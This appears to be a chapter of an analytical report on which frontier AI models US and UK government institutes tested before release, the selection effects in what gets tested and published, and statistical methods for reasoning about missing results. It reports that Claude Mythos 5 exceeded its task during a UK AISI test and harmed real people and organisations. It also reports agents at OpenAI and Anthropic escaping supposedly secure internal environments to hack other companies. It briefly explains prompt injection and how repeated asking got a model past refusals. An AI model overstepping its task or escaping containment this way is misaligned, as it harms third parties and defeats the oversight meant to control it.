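Willison suggests a footnote for the top-ranked model, giving the number of variants its developer tested and their scores. The number of variants alone would be useful. Readers who knew that a model with 3,000 votes was the best of 27 could expect luck to have added up to about 13 points to its score, and could discount a smaller lead over a rival submitted only once.

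## Which frontier AI models have government testers seen before release?

Chatbot Arena shows which models it ranks, though not how many variants each developer tried. Governments that test frontier models publish no equivalent list, so readers have to work out which models they saw before release from the institutes' announcements, developers' launch reports and leaks to newspapers, which still leave many gaps.

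A promise made at a summit in 2023 has since led to signed agreements between CAISI and five companies. CAISI now tests more models than it did at first but publishes little about the American ones.

### From a summit promise to signed agreements

At the first international AI safety summit, which Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023, leading AI companies and a group of governments agreed that governments should help test new models before release. *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) reports that Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, set up AISI the same month. The agreement had no legal force and left open how early a company had to hand over a model.

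Politico reported in April 2024 that most leading laboratories had not yet let AISI test a model before release, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Some obstacles were practical, since a developer may keep changing a model until shortly before launch.

In August 2024 the US AI Safety Institute, as CAISI was then called, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that provided for access to major new models before and after release, and for joint research on measuring and reducing risks. By the end of that year the US and UK institutes had jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release, and published a report on each.

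US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the American institute into CAISI in June 2025. NIST recently began calling it CAISSI, now that the Trump administration prefers the term "super intelligence" to "AI".

On 5 May 2026, CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its two earlier agreements to match the administration's priorities, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The agreements allow CAISI to test models before and after release, do related research with the companies, and work in classified settings. Experts from other parts of government may take part. Developers often supply versions of their models with safeguards reduced or removed.

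NIST's announcement sets no minimum number of models, no minimum testing time and no penalty for a developer that withholds a model from testing. It describes any resulting product changes as voluntary. A company with an agreement therefore seems to decide whether to submit each new model. The agreement makes submitting easier, because the lawyers have already settled confidentiality and the engineers have set up secure access.

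### What the count of 40 evaluations reveals

In the same announcement, NIST reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of advanced models that remained unreleased. That is an average of about two evaluations a month since the first agreements.

The figure does not show how many models CAISI has tested. Forty evaluations could mean 40 models tested once each, or 10 models each tested separately for hacking, biology, chemistry and weak safeguards. NIST doesn't separate tests before release from tests afterwards, or break the total down by company. It also doesn't say how many models the companies released without a CAISI test, which is needed to calculate a participation rate.

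Most of the 40 results are not public. By early May 2026 the American unit had published findings from at least five evaluations of named models or groups of models: the two joint tests of 2024, and its own tests of DeepSeek's models, Kimi K2 Thinking and DeepSeek V4 Pro, all from Chinese companies. If there are no others and all five are among the 40, about one result in eight is public. But NIST may have counted only tests done under agreements with developers, which would exclude the three evaluations of Chinese models and lower the share to about one in twenty.

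### Which releases did they test?

The table lists the newest American models, the Chinese models that CAISI has written about, and major American releases for which there is some evidence of a government test or of a decision not to allow one. "Before" and "after" mean that the test took place before or after the model's release, and "yes" means that the timing is unclear. "Unknown" means that no test is confirmed, though there may have been one, since a developer may mention a government test only in its own launch report.

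| Release | Model | Developer | AISI test | CAISI test | Result published |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oct 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (upgraded) | Anthropic | Before | Before | Yes, jointly |
| Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | Before | Before | Yes, jointly |
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | Before | Before | Test mentioned by developer |
| Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | Before | Before | Test described by developer |
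| Aug 2025 | DeepSeek V3.1 | DeepSeek | Unknown | After | Yes, by CAISI |
| Nov 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot AI | Unknown | After | Yes, by CAISI |
| Apr 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Yes, with early access | Unknown | Yes, by AISI |
| Apr 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | Unknown | Yes | Yes, by CAISI |
| June 2026 | Claude Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Yes | Unknown | Yes, by AISI |
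| June 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Z.ai | Unknown | Yes | Yes, by CAISI |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | Yes | Yes | Yes, jointly |
| Aug 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | Unknown | Yes | Yes, by CAISI |
| 1 Sept 2026 | Claude Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | Not before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| 3 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | Yes, in release week | Unknown | Unknown |
| 22 Sept 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Reportedly not before release | Unknown | Unknown |
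| 22 Sept 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | OpenAI | Reportedly not before release | Unknown | Unknown |
| Oct–Nov 2026 | Gemini 4 | Google DeepMind | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9 Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 | Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| By Nov 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

All the models CAISI has reported on since 2025 are Chinese. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* rated DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. NIST judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at the time of its release, but behind the leading American models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* put that model about eight months behind the frontier.

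CAISI can test an open-weight model without asking its developer, so publishing the result doesn't risk upsetting a commercial partner. It also has a motive to publish, since these reports show American companies in the lead. A senator who supports CAISI's work praised it for showing this. The findings may well be correct, but readers of CAISI's recent reports would learn much more about the weaknesses of Chinese models than of American ones.

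The reports do contain some information about American models, because CAISI compares the Chinese models with them. In July 2026, CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on TLO, a simulated company network that a model has to break into. Kimi K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts. According to NIST (2026), four closed models had already succeeded, the best two in six and seven of ten attempts.

The table has a selection effect, because most of the Chinese models are in it because CAISI published something about them. Any other Chinese models that CAISI tested privately would be missing. The table therefore shows that CAISI hardly ever publishes reports on American models, but not that it publishes everything it learns about Chinese ones.

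### The Mythos 5.1 episode

AISI had early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the first of Anthropic's Mythos models, according to the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment*. Anthropic considered the model too good at hacking to release to the public, and shared it with a group of technology and security companies so they could fix vulnerabilities first. Sceptics suspected a publicity stunt. CMS's *Mythos, Project Glasswing and regulating catastrophic risk caused by AI models* points out that AISI's evaluation confirmed the model could carry out multi-stage attacks.

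US officials feared that users could get around the guardrails of the next generation, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models in June 2026 after a White House directive, according to PBS's *Anthropic disables new AI model after White House security directive*. Export restrictions barred foreigners from using either model until the government lifted the restrictions.

AISI also tested Mythos 5 and published a report on 4 August. For the test, AISI disabled the model's safeguards, left internet access on, and asked the model to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the task and affected real people and organisations, as Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes. AISI no longer leaves internet access on by default in such tests.

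On 1 September Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1, a model with relaxed safeguards, for approved partners only. The *Financial Times* then reported that Anthropic had declined to submit it to AISI, although it had given similar American organisations access. This was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of its pre-release tests, according to Kelly (2026), in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. (That count must start after the slow beginnings of early 2024.)

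Anthropic had written in its launch announcement that the model was "only available to a set of U.S. organizations". It added that it was working with the US government to give more partners access, including foreign ones, as quickly as possible. Britain's Cabinet Office responded that AISI continued to work closely with companies, including Anthropic. Jones reported that AISI had tested OpenAI's Astra model in the same week that Anthropic left AISI out.

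On 24 September, Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) until the US government had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cybersecurity. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that a British official confirmed Politico's account to Bloomberg the next day. A senior American official told Politico that OpenAI and Anthropic were American companies and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model that comes out". Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg.

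AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute lacked access to Anthropic's model. By then, the number of models it could not access had probably grown. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September, and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna the same day. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that AISI would not get to test these three models, but neither company had confirmed this.

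British observers worried not only about the one missing test but also that the US government alone would come to review frontier AI, according to Ruberry (2026) in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*. AISI depends on foreign companies for nearly everything it tests before release, so a request from their home government can stop its work without any change in British law.

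On 11 October the *Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had reversed its decision and that American developers could again give AISI early access. Representatives of President Trump, OpenAI and Anthropic did not immediately respond to questions from Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Permission to give access doesn't establish that either company then gave AISI the models it had missed, or the ones they released in November.

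### What the missing test says about the model

Anthropic had regularly let AISI test its models. Four weeks after AISI published an embarrassing report about Mythos 5, Anthropic launched the next version without an AISI test. Under the theory of unravelling, a developer deserves suspicion if it drops a test it regularly takes after a bad result, so without the White House request, a reader could have made a good case against Anthropic.

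The later reports make that explanation much less likely. The request also applied to OpenAI, which had not just received an embarrassing report. The reason officials gave concerned where the companies were based and when American systems would be secure, not how any model had scored. In October, Anthropic published its own study of the Mythos 5 incident alongside an independent report on AISI's website, which a company trying to get away from the institute would be unlikely to do.

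A missing test is much stronger evidence of a flaw when developers decide which models to test than when a government blocks most tests. Suppose, using invented numbers, that one new model in five has a serious flaw that AISI would find. If developers choose freely and skip the test for 80 percent of flawed models and 10 percent of sound ones, a missing test raises the chance of a flaw from 20 to 67 percent. If a government instead blocks 90 percent of tests regardless of model quality, and developers choose as before in the remaining cases, the test will be missing for 98 percent of flawed models and 91 percent of sound ones. Its absence then raises the chance of a flaw only from 20 to 21 percent.

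The evidence leaves some doubt. Politico reported only that Anthropic appeared to have complied with the request, and Anthropic has not said publicly that it would otherwise have given Mythos 5.1 to AISI. The American official's claim about a policy for every new frontier model is also hard to reconcile with AISI's test of Astra, unless American agencies had already finished testing that model. Anthropic also complied by choice, since the request was not an order.

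The missing test may even be a sign of how capable the model is. If officials hold back the models they consider most useful to hackers, AISI's results will be missing more often for the strongest models than for weaker ones. Anyone using those results to track the hacking ability of frontier models would then underestimate it. In statistical terms, the data would be missing not at random with respect to capability, even if they were missing at random with respect to how well the developer had made the model behave.

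The public loses information in either case. AISI published its findings on Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, including the unflattering ones. If American agencies test a model first and keep their results secret, and AISI never gets the model, people outside the two governments and the company may never learn what government testing found.

### A framework that outsiders cannot read

At the same time, the US government was making its own testing more secret. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), which told agencies to develop a classified test of AI models' hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), an intelligence agency, decides which models do well enough to count as "covered frontier models".

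The order also called for a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them. A shorter period, such as two days, would also comply. An earlier draft reportedly allowed 90 days. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for releasing a model.

The threshold is classified, so readers don't know which models were supposed to be tested. If a new model is released with no sign of government testing, its developer may have refused, or the NSA may have decided that the model wasn't capable enough to matter. These explanations have opposite implications, and readers can't tell from the public record which is correct.

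A week after the order, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that administration officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while the government carried out the order, though CAISI would continue to test models internally. The *Journal* relied on unnamed sources. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* quotes a White House spokeswoman's reply, which neither confirmed nor denied the instruction. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was reportedly one of the officials behind the instruction. His office later asked the companies to hold their models back from AISI.

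Members of Congress took the report seriously. On 26 June the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to Cairncross and another White House official, asking them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible". In August Congressman Khanna (2026) complained to the Commerce Department that CAISI was no longer publishing its results. Neither letter independently confirms the pause, because Budd was responding to the *Journal* and Khanna does not seem to have had inside knowledge.

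Any pause was incomplete. CAISI and AISI released their joint findings on Kimi K3 on 23 July, and Khanna cited them in the same letter. NIST also lists a publication on GLM-5.3, which came out in mid-August. Perhaps the instruction covered only American models, or officials lifted it after a few weeks. CAISI had published almost nothing on named American models since 2024, so the pause may have changed less for the public than the headlines suggested.

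The White House announced on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework, but it did not disclose the document, the measurements it would use or the start date for testing (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the tests deal with cybersecurity. A model could therefore go through the framework without anyone checking whether it helps people make biological weapons or deceives its users, although CAISI may test for such things separately.

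*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (Axios, 2026) cites three sources who said that the White House did not plan to publish the framework and that only participating companies would see the details. Officials went through it with industry representatives on 4 August, but companies that weren't invited didn't know what was in it. This creates a new selection effect, because a small developer can hardly volunteer for a process whose terms it has never seen, and its absence would show only that it wasn't invited.

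More than a month later, on 10 September, CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the document was still secret. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, had sued under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many government records. The government handed over 132 pages, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. Around the beginning of November, the administration declined to produce key documents despite its September agreement with the group, according to a letter from the National Cyber Director's office described in The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. In the meantime, six companies had signed the White House Accord, a public set of voluntary safety commitments, as Hiscott and Hendrycks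 (2026) reported in *AISN #83*.

### Is the secrecy justified?

The government's main argument is that a frontier model can find unrepaired weaknesses in computer systems. Officials wanted to secure American systems before anyone shared the models with partners, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). The reported pause at CAISI came amid concern that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Even Budd, who wanted more to be published, accepted that adversaries might steal American technology or tamper with AI systems.

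Keeping a test secret also makes it harder for developers to prepare for it, whether they want a high score or a low one to avoid unwelcome attention. NIST keeps its face recognition photographs secret for a similar reason.

But NIST publishes the rules of those tests, the names of the developers and the scores. The AI framework could likewise keep its tasks secret and make its rules public. Executive Order 14409 requires the benchmarking process to be classified, but not the framework itself. Publishing details such as how long testers get with a model or how a company applies to take part would help other developers, foreign governments and researchers a lot, while giving an attacker little.

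Publishing a list of tested models also seems fairly safe, at least after their release. Companies already disclose which of their models are most dangerous. OpenAI, for example, publicly classifies Astra as having a "critical" level of cybersecurity capability. This weakens the objection, which officials might raise, that a list would point thieves towards the most dangerous models. A list without scores would let readers distinguish an untested model from one whose results are secret, and it would help them interpret CAISI's count of evaluations.

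Critics have objected to the secrecy. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports on the reaction to a process that only a select group of companies would know about. *The new secret White House AI rulebook*, an article on the website of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, says the leaked details don't seem to address many of the central concerns about AI safety. That criticism is hard to assess while the document is secret, which hurts the administration if the framework is better than the leaks suggest.

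The NSA's double role may be the more serious problem. Its director helps set the standard for a covered frontier model and then decides which models meet it, so nobody outside can catch a mistake. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, act as independent assessors. These centres already have secure facilities and staff with the right skills, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. The paper also proposes that NIST publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner.

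This would answer much of the security objection, since the assessors could do their work without publishing dangerous details. It would do less to inform the public. The centres already work for the agencies whose judgements they would check, and those agencies would still make the final decision. Unless the government also released a list of the models assessed, outsiders could not tell whether a developer had submitted its strongest model, a weaker one or none.

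## Which AI systems go untested, and what can still be learned about them?

Government testers mostly see major new models from a few large American companies. Much of the AI in use falls outside that group, as do the most powerful models in existence. Outsiders can test some of these systems without permission. For the rest, they can at least estimate how much the missing results could change the overall findings.

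### Models that never leave the company

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and have struggled to make them safe enough to release. People at both companies were debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If the companies did so, tests timed to public releases would miss their most capable models.

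Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, but some of the evidence is public. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years.

A model can also do harm even if no customer ever uses it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that by August 2026, AI agents at both companies had got onto the internet from supposedly secure internal environments and hacked into other companies. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share open-weight models.

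Outsiders can learn a little about what happens inside AI companies. CAISI reports 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. METR has proposed that developers work with it to publish evidence about their internal use of AI, such as whether an agent could do serious harm without being caught. But testers with access can't always publish what they find. Transluce's agreement with OpenAI, for example, doesn't allow it to publish findings about internal-only models.

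Brundage and colleagues want auditors to examine everything a company does with AI, including internal use. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) urges OpenAI to assess the risks of internal use before deploying a model widely within the company.

The strongest systems are missing from these public tests, whereas in face recognition the main worry was that developers of weak software would not take part. Anyone who treats the best publicly tested model as the limit of what AI can do will underestimate AI's abilities, and people preparing for AI-assisted hacking may have less time than they think.

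### Updates after a test

A developer can change a model, or the software around it, after an outsider has tested it. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks. Most small updates probably have little effect on safety, but someone has to identify the exceptions.

As of November 2026, METR's list of model evaluation reports has no entries between GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025 and GPT-5.6 Sol in late June 2026. In those seven months, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.5, and Anthropic released several versions of Claude Opus. METR may have tested some of these models without publishing a report, and other testers certainly examined a few.

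Version numbers are a poor guide to which updates need a new test. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* counts GPT-5.5 among the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI has seen since it began testing, although the version number suggests a modest revision. An agreement that covers only "major" new models therefore gives a lot of power to whoever decides which models are major.

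### Developers outside the agreements

The Future of Life Institute's index covers four of the five companies that have CAISI agreements and five companies that don't. A panel of seven experts graded the companies on evidence up to 3 June 2026.

| Company | Overall score (out of 4.3) | Grade for risk assessment | Answered the institute's survey | CAISI agreement announced by May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
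| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | No |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | F | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | F | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | D- | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The risk assessment grade covers both a company's in-house tests for dangerous abilities and outside testing. Four of the five companies without an agreement got failing grades. xAI got a poor grade despite having an agreement, but that agreement was only a month old when the institute stopped collecting evidence.

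The index gives companies credit for answering its survey, and the experts have less information about those that don't answer. This could help explain why the five companies that answered have the five highest scores, a pattern that also looks like unravelling. Z.ai, which answered, scored 0.01 higher than Alibaba Cloud, which didn't. A low score therefore partly measures how little a company discloses, and may be a weaker measure of how dangerous its models are.

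These nine are also among the best-known developers in the world. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) found that outside researchers mostly test popular models. American models get the most attention, followed by Chinese ones, and less prominent models get far less. Reuel and colleagues accept that their search, which favoured visible models, may account for part of this pattern.

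### Products built on tested models

An AI agent is software that uses a model to carry out tasks with little supervision, such as filling in forms on websites or editing files. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, documents 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Nearly all ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, whose developers take part in external evaluation. Yet Staufer and colleagues found no public information for 135 of the index's 240 safety entries.

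According to the AI Agent Index website, 23 of the 30 agents had no public information about third-party testing, and developers disclosed no in-house safety results for 25. Developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself for four of the 13 most autonomous agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. All four come from companies that also built the underlying model.

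A test of the underlying model is a poor substitute for a test of the agent built on it. An agent adds tools, memory and permission to act, and these create new ways to fail. In a prompt injection attack, for example, someone hides instructions in a web page or email, and an agent that reads it follows them. A chatbot without access to an inbox can't forward its user's private emails, even if it follows such instructions. The University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* reports that developers often document the model but disclose little about the agent.

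A blank in the index means that Staufer and colleagues found nothing public, so some of these companies may have commissioned private tests. The index also leaves out internal tools and specialised agents, such as those for legal analysis, so a law firm buying such an agent can't use the index to check whether anyone has tested it.

### Harms that testers rarely cover

Outsiders can test a model thoroughly for one kind of harm and ignore another. Reuel and colleagues looked at seven kinds of social impact, including bias, privacy, carbon emissions and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They examined 186 reports that developers published at release and 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (enough detail to understand the evaluation properly). Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outsiders' reports averaged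 2.64.

Some of that gap probably comes from how the researchers collected the reports. They found outside studies by searching for evaluations, but they included developers' release reports even if those contained none. The scores therefore don't show that outsiders describe a bias test three times as well as developers do.

Only 8 percent of developers' reports included anything about data and moderation work, and outside researchers published almost nothing on it. Researchers can test a chatbot for bias by sending it prompts, but they can't find out what the developer paid its moderators that way.

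Developers used to report more on environmental impact, so they evidently knew how to measure it, but such reporting fell significantly after the third quarter of 2023. One developer told the interviewers that the environment had become a touchy subject and that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run evaluations only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or are legally required.

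Government testers don't fill these gaps, because they concentrate on dangers such as hacking and biological weapons. Newer private tests may not fill them either. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduced an index of how well models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. Testing refusals overlaps with testing for sensitive content such as hate speech and violence, which was already the best-covered subject in Reuel and colleagues' data.

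### What tests without consent reveal

Researchers audited Amazon's face analysis without the company's permission by using the service as customers. They can do the same with a public chatbot, and they have more freedom with an open-weight model because they can run it on their own computers.

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on 16 June 2026. Z.ai published no results on the model's hacking ability, its safeguards, or how well it resists attackers who try to hijack it when it works as an agent. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), dated three weeks later, covers all three. CAISI downloaded the model, ran it on its own servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up correctly.

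GLM-5.2 never refused on ten tasks that involved building attacks on software, and it answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models in the comparison. But CAISI couldn't hijack it with any publicly available attack, and it seemed more resistant to hijacking than other open-weight models. It would therefore have been wrong to infer from Z.ai's missing hijacking results that GLM-5.2 was easier to hijack than its open-weight rivals.

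CAISI also checked a result that Z.ai did publish. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability roughly between those of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8. On a private software test that CAISI wrote, GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6.

Evaluators' access to closed models, whose parameters the developer keeps private, still depends partly on the developer's permission. CAISI measured the abilities of the American models with their system-level safeguards switched off, but the public gets them with the safeguards on. An ordinary customer testing a closed model's hacking ability might instead measure how well its safeguards block hacking requests.

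METR's list of reports shows how much developers' cooperation affects which models outsiders report on. Of its 15 reports, 12 were partnerships with OpenAI, Anthropic or both. The other three, which METR marks as having no company involvement, cover Chinese open-weight models from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen series. None of the reports covers a model from Google, Meta or xAI, although xAI has given METR access. METR could have tested these companies' public models as a customer, so the pattern also reflects its own priorities.

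A model missing from one tester's record may appear in another's. AISI reportedly did not have access to Claude Opus 5.5 before Anthropic released it on 22 September 2026, but METR presumably did, because it published a partnership report on the model that day.

### Why open models come off badly

AISI compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, with closed models on hacking. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On TLO, the 32-step simulated company network, GLM-5.2 got about as far as a closed model almost seven months older. For open models released from January to September 2025, AISI had found gaps of six to ten months.

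UK AISI thinks it slightly underestimated the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance. It also compared them only with closed models that companies had announced. If the reports of much stronger internal models are right, the best open models trail the best existing models by more than these figures.

Open-weight models compare less well on safety than on capability. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* describes an evaluation in which GLM-5.2 was a few months behind the frontier on capability but far behind on safety. Just Security reports that one DeepSeek model never refused when CAISI asked it to help with hacking and online scams, while comparable American models almost always refused. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models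 also did worst in a new tracker of how models behave as agents.

Much of this difference is real. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can filter requests, watch for misuse and ban users. It loses those options once people can download the model, and those people can often train away the model's refusals too. When DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused a task, AISI got it to comply by asking again a few times, without retraining the model.

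Selection could still exaggerate the difference between open and closed systems. Suppose there are five of each, and in each group the failure rates are 2, 4, 6, 12 and 26 percent. Testers examine all the open systems, but only the developers of the three best closed systems submit theirs. The tested open systems will have an average failure rate of 10 percent and the tested closed ones 4 percent, even though the two groups are equally good. A tester can avoid this by choosing the systems itself and using only public access, since developers then can't opt out.

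Test results also don't show how many people a weak model affects. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that Chinese open-weight models are already widely used across the American economy and that much of this use is hard to track. Without usage figures, nobody can calculate the failure rate that the average user encounters.

Tests done without the developer's consent also come late, because outsiders can't get a model until its developer makes it public. The developer of a closed model can still respond to a bad result by adding a filter or withdrawing the product, but the developer of an open-weight model can't change or recall the copies people already have.

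A staged release gives testers a little time before a model can be downloaded. Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to make it downloadable by 27 July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited which tests the two institutes could run, so their estimate of its overall hacking ability rested on a single set of 41 tasks. The most serious kind of attack lets an attacker run any code on the target. Kimi K3 managed this on none of the tasks, while the strongest models managed it on about 20. If the tests had shown a more dangerous model, defenders would have had a few days' warning, but neither institute had the power to stop the release.

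### How much could the missing results matter?

Even when nobody can test some of the systems, a reader can work out the lowest and highest share that could meet a given standard. In the ten-system example, six systems have results. Suppose a buyer requires a failure rate of at most 5 percent, and five of the six meet that standard. The share of all ten that meets it is then between 50 percent, if none of the four untested systems do, and 90 percent, if all four do.

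The economist Charles Manski developed these worst-case bounds around 1990. For a pass rate, they are

lowest possible pass rate = share of systems tested × pass rate among tested systems

highest possible pass rate = lowest possible pass rate + share of systems untested

In the example, 83 percent of the tested systems pass, but the true pass rate is 50 percent, the bottom of the range. The range is 40 points wide because 40 percent of the systems have no result, and testing the same six again would not narrow it. Each test of an untested system narrows it by 10 points, whatever the result. If researchers tested the systems with failure rates of 8 and 12 percent without their developers' consent, both would fail, and the range would shrink to between 50 and 70 percent.

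Bounds on an average are often too wide to be very useful. The six tested systems have an average failure rate of 3.5 percent, and each of the untested systems could have any rate from 0 to 100 percent, so the average for the whole field lies between 2.1 and 42.1 percent.

If we assume that the untested systems pass no more often than the tested ones, the upper limit on the share of the field that passes falls from 90 percent to 83. That assumption seems reasonable for a cheap, well-known test that developers avoid when they expect to do badly. It would be a poor assumption for a government hacking test if officials hold back the most capable models.

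The same arithmetic applies to the AI Agent Index, where some public information about third-party testing exists for seven of the 30 agents. Even if all seven had passed a particular safety test, the share of the 30 that would pass could be anywhere from 23 to 100 percent.

Calculating the bounds also requires a count of the untested systems. The index has a fixed list of 30, but nobody outside the laboratories knows how many internal models exist. If the buyer in the example can't tell whether the field has ten systems or fifteen, the pass rate could be anywhere from 33 to 93 percent.

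### Can statistics fill in the missing results?

In the 1970s, the economist James Heckman worked on a similar problem with wages. Researchers wanted to know what women could earn, but had wages only for women with jobs. Those who could earn the most were more likely to take a job, so the average wage of working women overstated what women in general could earn. Heckman's correction uses a model of who enters the record to estimate the size of the distortion. Applied to AI tests, it says that

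average failure rate of tested systems = average failure rate of all similar systems + ρσλ

Similar systems are those that share features an analyst can observe, such as size, price and type of developer. The last term is the distortion, and it has three parts:

- ρ is the correlation between the unobserved reasons for entering a test and the unobserved reasons for failing it. It is negative if developers tend to enter when they privately expect few failures.
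- σ is the spread of failure rates that the observed features don't explain.
- λ depends on how likely such a developer was to enter. If nine in ten similar developers enter, λ is about 0.2. If half enter it is about 0.8, and if one in ten enters it is about 1.75.

Suppose ρ is −0.5 and σ is 10 percentage points. When half of similar developers enter, the tested systems' average failure rate is about 4 points below the average for all similar systems, so the analyst adds 4 points to estimate that average. When nine in ten enter, the correction is only about 1 point.

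The analyst has to estimate ρσ from the data. Developers who were unlikely to enter but did so anyway should have unusually good results, and the estimate relies on this pattern. To use it, the analyst needs a variable that affects how likely developers are to enter but not how good their systems are. Without one, the estimate depends almost entirely on the assumption that the unobserved reasons for entering follow a bell curve.

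Such an independent driver is hard to find in AI. Large companies can more easily afford a test, but they can also afford better safety work. A developer's home country affects which governments it deals with, but also which chips it can buy. The White House request to keep new models from AISI is a better candidate because it came from outside the companies. But officials may have been most worried about the most capable models, and the request affected only a handful of releases before the government reversed it.

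The small number of developers is also a problem. Studies of wages can draw on thousands of people, but the Future of Life Institute's index covers only nine companies, so one company's decision to enter or stay out could greatly change the estimate.

Heckman's method also needs data on the observable features of systems that were not submitted, so that the analyst can model which systems are submitted. A researcher could collect this data for public products such as agents. For models that a company uses only internally, outsiders usually lack both this data and a list of the models.

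## How do the terms of access shape what outside testers can report?

Models that companies use only internally are the hardest to judge from outside. In early 2026, METR got access to some of these models at four companies, on terms that gave the companies some control over what the public would learn. It later worked with Anthropic for eleven weeks and saw much more, but could publish only part of the evidence.

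### A pilot that companies could leave unseen

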